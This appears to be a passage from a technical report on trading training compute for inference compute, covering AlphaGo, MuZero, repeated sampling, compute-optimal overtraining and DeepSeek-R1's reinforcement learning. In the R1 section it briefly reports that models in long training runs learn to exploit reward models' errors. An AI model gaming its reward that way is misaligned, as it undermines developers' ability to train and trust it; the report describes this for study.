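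Larger networks do not always play better. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that in checkers and the African board game Oware, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions recur unusually often in the training data. The largest networks judged these positions better than smaller networks did, but they were worse at judging early positions, which matter more.

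### Go and poker

Search helped greatly in Go, a much larger game than Hex. Silver and colleagues trained a bigger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and tested it with and without search. Its rating was 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move, and 3,055 when it played the move to which its network gave the highest probability.

For comparison, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was rated 3,144, and the version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. The network alone was therefore in the range of professional players but well short of the strongest. With search, the same network played far better than any human, which is Cunningham's strong grade of superhuman. But the network had learned from millions of earlier searches, so search had also greatly improved the moves it made without searching.

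Silver and colleagues did not measure how much more training the network would need to reach 5,185 without search. At the Hex rate of 500 points per factor of ten, closing the 2,130-point gap would take about 18,000 times as much training compute. At the Connect Four rate, it would take several billion times as much. These rates may not hold in Go, and both come from programs that used search, so the figures only roughly indicate how valuable search was.

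The original AlphaGo shows that search has diminishing returns. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, ran it for two seconds per move on different amounts of hardware. Going from one graphics processor to eight raised its rating from 2,181 to 2,890. Going from eight to 280, a 35-fold increase spread over many machines, raised it only to 3,168.

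AlphaGo is also an example of training compute replacing inference compute. It could judge a position by playing many games from that position to the end (rollouts) and counting the wins, or by running a value network trained to predict who would win such games. A single run of the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts by AlphaGo's strongest move-choosing network and used 15,000 times less computation.

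Poker needs a different kind of search because players cannot see each other's cards. The value of a bet depends on how the player acts with other hands. For example, if someone bets big only when bluffing, opponents will always call. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the leading approach, regret minimization. The program plays through a situation many times and records each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then shifts probability towards the actions with the highest regret. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the program's average strategy approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

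Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus used this approach to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. It worked out a coarse strategy for the whole game in advance, then during play calculated a more detailed one for the situation it had reached. The victory shows that computing during play can contribute to superhuman results even with hidden information, but not how much of Libratus's strength came from that computation.

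### Search guided by human play

AlphaGo Zero learned nothing from people, so it is a poor model for a language model trained on human text. The original AlphaGo is closer. Its policy network, which proposes moves, learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions on an online Go server. The players ranked from 6 to 9 dan, the upper amateur grades on the server. The program's rollouts used a second, faster policy, also trained on human games. Only the value network learned from games that the program had played against itself. Silver and colleagues rated several combinations of these parts:

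| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained policy network, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with the policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Search with the policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Search with all three | 2,890 |

The third version is the closest to pure imitation plus search. It had learned about good play only from human games, and the rules of the game determined who won each rollout. Search improved its rating by about 900 points. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur rank, and an older program ranked 6 dan was rated 1,929. By that conversion, the policy alone was almost two ranks below 6 dan, and search brought it to about 8 dan.

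So the policy alone played worse than the people it imitated, and search brought it up to their level but not clearly beyond it. Fan Hui's rating on the same scale was 2,908, almost 500 points above that of the policy with search. AlphaGo matched his rating only after its developers added the value network, and it beat him 5–0 when it also had many more processors.

Silver and colleagues found that the policy trained on human data guided search better than a version trained further through self-play. Without search, the self-play version beat the human-trained policy in more than 80 per cent of games. They suggest that people consider a range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one, which would leave the search with fewer moves to choose from.

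Jacob and colleagues found a similar gap in chess between imitators and the people they imitate. They started with Maia, a set of networks each trained on about 10 million online games to predict the moves of players at a particular rating level. At low temperatures, the weakest Maia networks play better than the people they imitate, as in the chess experiment by Zhang and colleagues. But learning to predict strong players' moves doesn't teach a network the calculation behind them, so the network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of points short of those players, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan.

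Jacob and colleagues therefore added a tree search of only 50 simulations per move. They adjusted the constant *c* to keep the search close to human play. Raising *c* favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, and lowering it gives more weight to the search's own estimates of who is winning. With a suitable setting, the 1900 network's accuracy in predicting human moves rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent, but it fell to 52.4 per cent when the search departed too far from the network. With some settings, the network with search predicted human moves better and won more than 90 per cent of games against the same network without search.

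A score of 90 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 380 rating points, so a short search could plausibly close most of the gap between the network and the players it was trained on. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people, but they found that search improved each network's predictions most for players rated higher than those in its training data. Search therefore changes a network's play in some of the ways that a stronger player differs from a weaker one, which is some evidence that it can take a network a little beyond the players it imitates.

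Better search does not remove all the effects of imitation, though. Silver and colleagues combined AlphaGo Zero's search with a network of the same design trained on human games. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The comparison isn't entirely even, because they gave value estimates little weight when training the network on human games, to stop it memorising results. Still, with the same search, the program became much stronger by learning from its own games than by learning from people's.

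### Search inside a learned model

The Go and chess programs described so far all used the exact rules to work out what each move would lead to. A language model reasoning about the world has no such rules, so it must rely on its own predictions. The closest game experiment is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built to search without knowing the rules (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019).

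One part of MuZero's network converts what it observes into a list of numbers, its internal state. A second part takes this state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and any immediate reward. A third part uses each state to predict good moves and the eventual result. The search runs entirely on these states. They don't have to describe the board accurately, because the network is trained only to predict moves, results and rewards. MuZero still gets the legal moves in the current position from the real game, but not the legal moves in later positions it searches.

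Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go using searches of about 0.1 seconds, then allowed it up to 10 seconds per move. MuZero searches with a learned model of the game, while AlphaZero is given the exact rules. MuZero kept improving with more search time and matched AlphaZero even when searching 100 times longer than in training.

Search helped much less on 57 Atari video games. MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move, and its average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell a little as the search grew longer. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its model of these games was less accurate than its model of Go. There may also have been less to gain. MuZero played well even with one simulation, which amounts to choosing moves without looking ahead, so the network may already have learned most of what planning could add.

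The Go result shows that long searches can help even when the model of the game's rules is imperfect. But MuZero learned its model from the results of its moves in the real game, which corrected the model's errors in the situations where it would later search. A model trained only on text has not had its errors corrected this way.

### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Looking further ahead can also make a program choose worse moves. In the early 1980s, researchers found this effect, called lookahead pathology, in artificial games. They were studying minimax search, which assumes that each player will choose the move that looks best for them.

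A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program judges positions as won or lost and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently for each position. It has to choose between two moves, and the opponent has ten possible replies to each. All ten replies lose after the good move, but one of them wins after the bad move. If the program judges the position after each move without looking at the replies, and guesses when the two look equal, it picks the good move 90 per cent of the time.

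Now suppose the program looks one step further and judges all the replies instead. The good move looks good only if the program judges all ten losing replies correctly, which happens 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Otherwise, at least one reply seems to win for the opponent. The bad move usually looks bad too, so the program often has to guess, and it now picks the good move only 65 per cent of the time. Judging more positions gives it more chances to make an error, and because it assumes the opponent will choose the best reply, one error is enough to make the good move look bad.

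The effect is rare in real games. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, so the program is not making ten unrelated judgements. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises earlier work that traced the effect to many possible moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and evaluations that take only a few distinct values. That work found the effect in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah, but did not find it to be widespread.

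Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same weakness. They generated artificial games in which they could set the critical rate, the chance that any move other than a designated best one forfeits a win. To make the program's errors realistic, they drew its evaluations from those the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions. They increased the search from 10 simulations to 100,000.

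When every wrong move was fatal, more search made decisions worse in every setting tested. At a critical rate of 90 per cent, the problem appeared mainly when there were many possible moves and the search explored widely. At 50 per cent, it almost disappeared. In chess, 40 to 50 per cent of the positions sampled had critical rates above 90 per cent, but the rate varies during a game, so this does not mean that chess programs have this problem.

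They also proved that the effect can occur even when the program judges every position correctly, if every wrong move is fatal and the program explores widely enough. Monte Carlo tree search rates a move by the average value of the positions it has examined that follow from that move. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions becomes nearly the same whether the first move was right or wrong. A program that examines all positions evenly therefore compares two almost identical averages, even though one of the moves wins by force.

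More search kept helping in Jones's Hex experiments and in MuZero's Go searches. The danger that more search will make play worse is greatest when one wrong step ruins a line of play and the program cannot reliably identify that step. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting performance against the amount of search in each new application before relying on more search.

### What games provide

AlphaGo Zero used the exact rules of Go to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and score finished games, so every position it examined could occur in a real game, however far ahead it searched. In most language tasks, the model has to predict the consequences of each step, and after an early mistake, the rest of its reasoning can be about a situation that would never arise.

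Games also have a clear winner. If AlphaGo Zero's network overrated a type of position, the program lost games from such positions, and training on those losses lowered the estimate. Many questions people ask language models have no such check on the answer.

The third advantage is unlimited practice. When AlphaGo's developers first trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself, and the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Developers can also generate new programs and formal proofs and check them automatically, but they cannot generate new recessions with known outcomes.

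## Experiments that trade training for inference in language models

Researchers can measure what inference compute adds to a language model most directly by keeping its weights fixed and changing only how they use it. They can sample one answer or ten thousand, choose among them by different rules, and compare the result with a single answer from a larger model. The best-known experiments of this kind are from 2024. Newer models have surpassed the ones tested, but the comparisons still show what more attempts can add and where the gains stop.

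### The chance that one of k answers is right

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a problem each time it tries. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

On any single problem, pass@k climbs from a few per cent to near certainty over roughly a hundredfold increase in attempts. An average over many problems rises much more gradually, as an invented benchmark of four problems shows:

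| Success rate in one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| **Average: 14%** | **36%** | **61%** | **85%** |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 22 to 25 points to the average, because it brings the next problem within reach.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real data. They looked at 128 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and at the answers of Pythia, a family of small open models. On each problem, −log(pass@k) fell exponentially, as the formula requires. For the benchmark as a whole, it followed a power law:

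−log(average pass@k) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

They proved that, for large *k*, this curve appears if the density of problems with a very low success rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), and, under mild assumptions, only if it is. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *b* is 1 and the average chance of solving a problem within *k* attempts is *k*/(*k* + 1). Ten times as many attempts then leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved. A benchmark with more very hard problems has a smaller *b*, so extra attempts help less. The smooth curve therefore depends partly on which problems the benchmark contains, and it doesn't describe problems that the model has no chance of solving.

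### Finding a right answer and recognising it

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem. They distinguish coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from precision, how often a system can pick out the correct answers among those it generated. Coverage is pass@k averaged over the benchmark.

If a program can check every answer, coverage is also the final score. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also cost less than one by GPT-4o, fixing 29.6 per cent of the bugs for $10.80 in total, against 24 per cent for $39. But the benchmark's own tests decided which attempts counted, and a programmer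 facing a new bug may not have such tests. The tests also gave inconsistent results for 11.3 per cent of the bugs when run repeatedly on the same program.

The problems in MATH have no automatic checker outside the benchmark's answer key, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes the most common final answer. Best-of-*k* takes the answer scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to judge answers. The third method is majority voting with each vote weighted by the reward model's score. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9 per cent at 100 samples to 98.4 per cent at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent, so on more than half the problems the model produced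 a correct answer that was not chosen.

A majority vote will almost never pick a right answer that appears once in a hundred samples, but a reward model could in principle identify it. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to right answers on easier school problems. Over 90 per cent were sound, so a better verifier would have good reasoning to detect. They did not check the reasoning of their weakest models, such as Pythia-160M, whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27 per cent with one sample to 57 per cent with 10,000. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted.

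More attempts cannot make up for every gap in training. The Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. They also compared the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal inference compute. The small model had higher coverage on school mathematics, MATH and formal proofs, but on CodeContests the large one was almost always the better use of compute.

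A model's training also affects how much it gains from repeated sampling. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for raising its success rate on a problem from 50 to 90 per cent, although 100 attempts would almost certainly solve that problem at either rate. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) instead weighted each training example by how much it would improve the result of a given number of attempts. On MATH, training a 7-billion-parameter model for 64 attempts raised pass@64 from 59.8 to 67.6 per cent. Its single-attempt score fell from 15.8 to 13.5 per cent, a drop hardly larger than the statistical error. In a separate experiment, training for majority voting raised the score of a 64-answer vote from 23.9 to at most 26.2 per cent. An exchange rate between training and inference compute measured on a model trained for single answers may therefore understate what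 inference compute can do, particularly where the answers can be checked.

### Equal compute, with and without a larger model

Brown and colleagues did not count training compute, but Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) did in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems. They first looked for the best way to use inference compute if the system could not use the answer key when choosing an answer.

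One method used a verifier that scores partial solutions. The researchers trained it by completing each partial solution many times and recording how often the completions were right. They used it mainly for beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions after each step. For the other method, they fine-tuned the model to revise its own earlier answers. The model changed about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a vote or a verifier still had to choose among the versions.

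The best method depended on how hard the problem was for the model. Easy problems gained most from revising one answer repeatedly, while harder ones also needed some fresh attempts. On easy problems, beam search got worse as the compute budget grew, because it selected solutions that the verifier scored too highly, such as ones that ended in repetitive steps. Picking the best method for each level of difficulty could match ordinary best-of-*k* with a quarter of the compute.

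Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training data. Let *X* be the small model's training compute and *Y* the inference compute it would use over its lifetime giving single answers. A model *M* times larger uses *M*(*X* + *Y*) in total. To use the same total, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

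*M* + (*M* − 1) × *X*/*Y* = *M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

where *R* is the number of inference tokens divided by the number of training tokens. The 3 is there because a training token costs three times as much as an inference token. With *M* = 14, the three workloads they tested give very different allowances:

| Inference tokens per training token (*R*) | Extra inference the small model can afford |
|---|---|
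| 0.16 | About 258 times |
| 0.79 | About 63 times |
| 22 | About 16 times |

At low *R*, the small model with extra inference generally beat the large one on easy and medium problems and sometimes on hard ones. Pretraining the larger model was usually more effective on the hardest problems, or when the model would be used heavily. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of problems, where the small model almost never produced a right answer to select.

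The comparison favored inference compute because the large model gave only one answer per problem, with no search. Snell and colleagues also sorted the problems by difficulty using the answer key and 2,048 samples per problem, and did not include those samples in the compute total. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, warns that studies of inference compute often use information a deployed system would lack, omit some of the resources used, or count a problem as solved before the system has selected an answer. Snell and colleagues avoided the last of these flaws, and estimating difficulty with the verifier instead of the answer key gave similar gains in their search experiments. Their finding that small models can outperform larger ones on easy problems is therefore plausible, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

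Later work reported larger reversals. According to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with one billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on a 500-problem set from MATH if the search method suits the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues compared methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. They found that no method was always best, but that performance kept rising with the compute budget when each type of model used its best method. The exchange rate between training and inference compute therefore depends on the method as well as the model and the task, and a better method can improve it.

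### Exchange rates by type of task

In 2023, Epoch AI had already estimated how far inference could replace training for models like GPT-4, from published data on programming, mathematics and games. The last column converts its estimates into the extra inference needed for each tenfold cut in training:

| Type of task | Cut in training compute | Increase in inference compute | Rate per tenfold cut |
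|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks without specific facts or very particular skills | 10 times | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 100 |
| Tasks with sequential steps or separable parts | 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times | 10 to about 30 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | About 30 to 50 |

The rates are of the same order as the roughly 15 that Jones measured in Hex. Easy checking does not improve the rate much on these figures, but it lets inference compute keep replacing training compute for far longer.

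The evidence for the last row came mainly from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. When a problem counted as solved if any sample was right (pass@k), the fitted curves implied that training compute could be cut 10,000-fold if inference compute rose a millionfold. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, training compute could be cut at most tenfold, in return for a 28-fold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI had low confidence in the 10,000-fold estimate, which required extrapolating over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, even pass@k levelled off.

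In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason why verification should matter more as budgets grow. To get a model to use long answers well, a developer can train it to imitate successful solutions without a verifier, or use a signal of which answers are right to guide reinforcement learning or search. They prove that the advantage of the second approach can grow with √*H*, where *H* is the number of tokens the model may use, so quadrupling the budget would double the gap.

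The proof requires that the model's correct solutions to a problem vary a good deal, for instance in length or style, and that the model has a reasonable chance of producing solutions clearly better than its average. A model trained to imitate these solutions has to learn all of their variety, including the roundabout ones. Training or search with a verifier can ignore that variety and favour whatever works, as long as good solutions turn up often enough to be found. If the solutions vary little, imitation is easier and the verifier's advantage can disappear.

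### Training a model that will answer many times

A developer who expects to sample a model repeatedly can plan for this before training it. The usual guide to dividing training compute between model size and data is DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute but does not account for the compute needed to run the model.

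Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, choose the number of parameters *N*, training tokens *D* and attempts *k* together. The cost has two parts, 6*ND* for training and 2*Nk* for inference, where 2*Nk* counts one token per attempt. A developer pays for training once and for inference on every query, so Roberts and colleagues limit the two parts separately instead of fixing their sum:

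6*ND* ≤ *C*(train) and 2*Nk* ≤ *C*(inference)

They then fit a law for the average of −log(pass@k) on a task:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *G*/*k*^γ

*E* is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and the other constants measure how quickly performance improves with parameters, data and attempts. If the model uses its whole inference budget, *k* equals *C*(inference)/2*N*. Halving the model's size therefore allows twice as many attempts, and twice as much training data for the same training compute.

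Under this law, the best model is always smaller than the Chinchilla optimum. The Chinchilla optimum minimises the sum of the parameter and data terms for a given training budget. Near that minimum, training a slightly smaller model on slightly more data barely raises the sum, but the smaller model can make more attempts, which lowers the last term. How much smaller the best model is depends on the fitted constants, and Roberts and colleagues found that it was far smaller. They call training beyond the Chinchilla ratio overtraining.

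As a check, they also modelled pass@k directly by averaging 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over an estimated distribution of success rates *p* across questions. This distribution depends on the model's estimated loss on the task itself. The optimal amount of overtraining was even higher under this approach.

They fitted the laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 that they had overtrained themselves. They compared models with the same training and inference compute budgets on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and reached a pass@k of 49.9 per cent, while the best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters and reached 27.3 per cent. By the compute formulas, the smaller model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, over 3,000 per parameter, and had 27 attempts per question, while the larger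 was trained on about 9 billion tokens and had two attempts.

Overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, although both kinds of model scored close to zero on the hardest, a set of elementary science questions (0.14 against 0.07 per cent). Roberts and colleagues also fitted the laws without the 21 overtrained models and used the results to predict how those models would perform. The average error was 2.8 per cent for the first version of the laws and 8.4 per cent for the second. Fine-tuning narrowed the difference in recommended size but did not remove it.

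These results come from models with under a billion parameters, tested on questions with very short answers. Roberts and colleagues calculated pass@k from the probability that each model gave the correct answer, not by generating answers and choosing among them, so their law assumes a perfect verifier. If selection stops improving after about 100 samples, as it did in the mathematics tests by Brown and colleagues, extra attempts help less than the law implies and the best model is larger than it predicts. The case for small, overtrained models is strongest for programs and formal proofs, because software can check them.

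### When the smaller model is cheaper overall

Whether a small model that uses more tokens per query saves compute overall depends on how many queries it will answer. Emadi calculates the lifetime cost of a system as the cost of developing and updating it plus the cost of running every query. The following example leaves out updates and compares two hypothetical models that perform equally well. Model B has a tenth of model A's training compute, with parameters and training tokens each divided by √10, but uses 15 times as many tokens per query.

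| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10¹¹ | 3.16 × 10¹⁰ |
| Training tokens | 2 × 10¹² | 6.32 × 10¹¹ |
| Training compute (6*ND*) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Tokens per query | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Compute per query (2*NT*) | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 9.5 × 10¹⁴ |

Each of B's tokens costs less than a third as much as one of A's, so a query takes only 4.7 times as much compute, not 15 times. B saves 1.08 × 10²⁴ operations in training and uses an extra 7.5 × 10¹⁴ on each query. Dividing the first number by the second gives the break-even point:

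1.08 × 10²⁴ / (7.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.4 billion queries

For a research group that will run a million queries, B takes about a tenth as much total compute as A. For a service with 300 million queries a day, a figure Epoch AI uses as an illustration, B's total compute exceeds A's within five days.

The result is sensitive to the number of tokens B needs per query. With fewer than about 3,160, B would use less total compute however many queries it answered. If B needed 15 times as much compute per query, as in Hex, it would write about 47,000 tokens, and the break-even point would fall to about 390 million queries. Training a verifier for B, or counting the attention compute that long answers require, would lower the break-even point further. Users would probably also wait longer for B's answers, unless it could generate the tokens in parallel.

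A developer could also train a model with an amount of compute between A's and B's. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives a rule for the split that minimises total compute. If cutting training compute by β orders of magnitude requires α orders of magnitude more inference compute, training should receive a share α/(α + β) of the total. In the example, β is 1 and α is 0.68, because 10^0.68 is about 4.7, so training should receive about 40 per cent. At 1.4 billion queries, where A and B use the same total compute, a model with about a third of A's training compute would use roughly a third less in total than either, if the same exchange rate holds for models between A and B.

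## Experiments that train models to reason for longer

Most of the language models in the experiments above had learned to give a single answer, and researchers built sampling or search around them. Developers can instead train a model to make good use of a long chain of thought. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first public model of this kind. OpenAI showed in two charts that o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school students, rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. The research organisation Forethought warns in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that many people misread such charts. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute.

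OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1. DeepSeek published far more about its R1 model in January 2025, so R1 is the best case for following the method step by step.

### How a reward lengthens the chain of thought

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 37 billion active parameters. A short instruction asked the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The training algorithm, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then repeated four steps:

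1. The model makes 16 separate attempts at a question, sampled at temperature 1.
2. A program rewards each attempt. An attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer, or if its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. It can earn a further reward for keeping to the requested format.
3. The algorithm works out each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
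4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how far one update can move the model.

If all 16 attempts keep to the format, only correctness matters, and the advantages are these:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
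| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model. If every attempt at a question fails, the model learns nothing from that question, because no attempt did better than the others.

This reward doesn't depend on length, but it reinforces every token in a successful attempt, including any wrong turn the model noticed and the sentence in which it went back. If the model succeeds more often when it checks its work or tries a second method, training makes it do so more often, and its chains of thought get longer. R1-Zero's chains grew steadily during training, by hundreds and then thousands of tokens. At one point, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when it reconsidered a step.

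R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at questions during training, over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Both scores are superhuman in the weak sense that they are well above the average of the people who took the exam.

This training took little compute compared with pre-training. DeepSeek limited attempts to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 afterwards. By the formulas given earlier, and ignoring attention, generating the attempts and learning from them would have taken less than 3 per cent of pre-training compute even if every attempt had reached its limit. The gain came from inference compute as well as training compute, since the finished model used far more inference compute per question than the one DeepSeek started with.

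The method depends on a reward that the model cannot exploit. DeepSeek did not use trained reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had found that a model in a long training run learns to exploit the reward model's errors. It also left mathematical proofs out of the training data, because a program could not easily tell whether they were correct. The later R1 model also had to write well and be helpful, so DeepSeek did use reward models trained on preferences for it, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for more steps risked the same problem.

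### New ability or greater reliability

R1-Zero may have improved because training gave it abilities that its base model, the pre-trained model it started from, did not have. Or the base model may already have been able to solve these problems occasionally, and training made it succeed more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning adds ability by giving models many attempts at each problem. If it does, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve in hundreds of tries. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.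 On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of its attempts. After training, it solves the first problem 80 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average score is 40 per cent, against 5 per cent for the base model. But the trained model can never exceed 50 per cent, however many attempts it gets, while the base model passes 50 per cent at 14 attempts and reaches 99 per cent at 100. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data, where more problems had success rates near 100 per cent after training, but more also had a success rate of zero.

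In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. That share fell partly because training makes a model's answers less varied. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's helped a little, but did not close the gap between the two models.

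A wrong argument can end in the right number, so lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores. To check, the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These small samples give no sign that the base models mainly guessed. The curves also crossed in programming, which is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

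Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems were to the base model. The solutions were about as predictable as the more typical of the base model's own, and the team concludes that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model. This is weaker evidence than the repeated sampling, because predictability is an average per token, and a solution can look typical at every step even if the base model would never produce it. For example, if a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 83 per cent on average, the chance of its writing that exact solution is about 1 in 10⁸¹.

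DeepSeek's account partly agrees with Yue and colleagues. DeepSeek attributes R1-Zero's success partly to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pre-training data, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute allow them to realize it.

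The finding may not extend to all training of this kind, partly because Yue and colleagues studied training on a limited scale. One of the programming models they tested, which other developers had released, was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. In their own training runs, the model made 8 attempts per question, each of at most 8,192 tokens. When they raised the number of attempts to 32, the trained model solved slightly more problems at large *k*, though the base model still overtook it. They left open whether much longer training would change the result.

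The choice of problems could also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The sequence could help because of how GRPO updates the model. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a success only 1.6 per cent of the time, so the model rarely learns anything from that problem. If practice on easier problems first raises the success rate to 1 in 20, more than half of the groups contain a success, and the model can then learn to solve the problem.

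The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less clear on long tasks. Suppose a base model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, training raises this to 99 per cent, and one error ruins the result:

| Steps in the task | Base model succeeds | Trained model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 200 | About once in 1.4 billion attempts | 13% |

On a ten-step task, training only makes the model more reliable, and the base model does just as well with a few attempts. On a 200-step task, the base model would need more than a billion attempts, so in practice the trained model has a new ability, although it learned no new kind of step. The benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used consist mostly of problems short enough for a base model to solve within a few hundred attempts. They acknowledge that even random text would eventually produce a correct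 solution after an astronomical number of attempts, so their test is informative only when the number of attempts is feasible.

Most users also cannot use a success that happens once in 200 attempts, because outside programming and formal proof they rarely have a reliable way to pick out the correct answer. For these users, reliability matters more than what the model could do in hundreds of tries.

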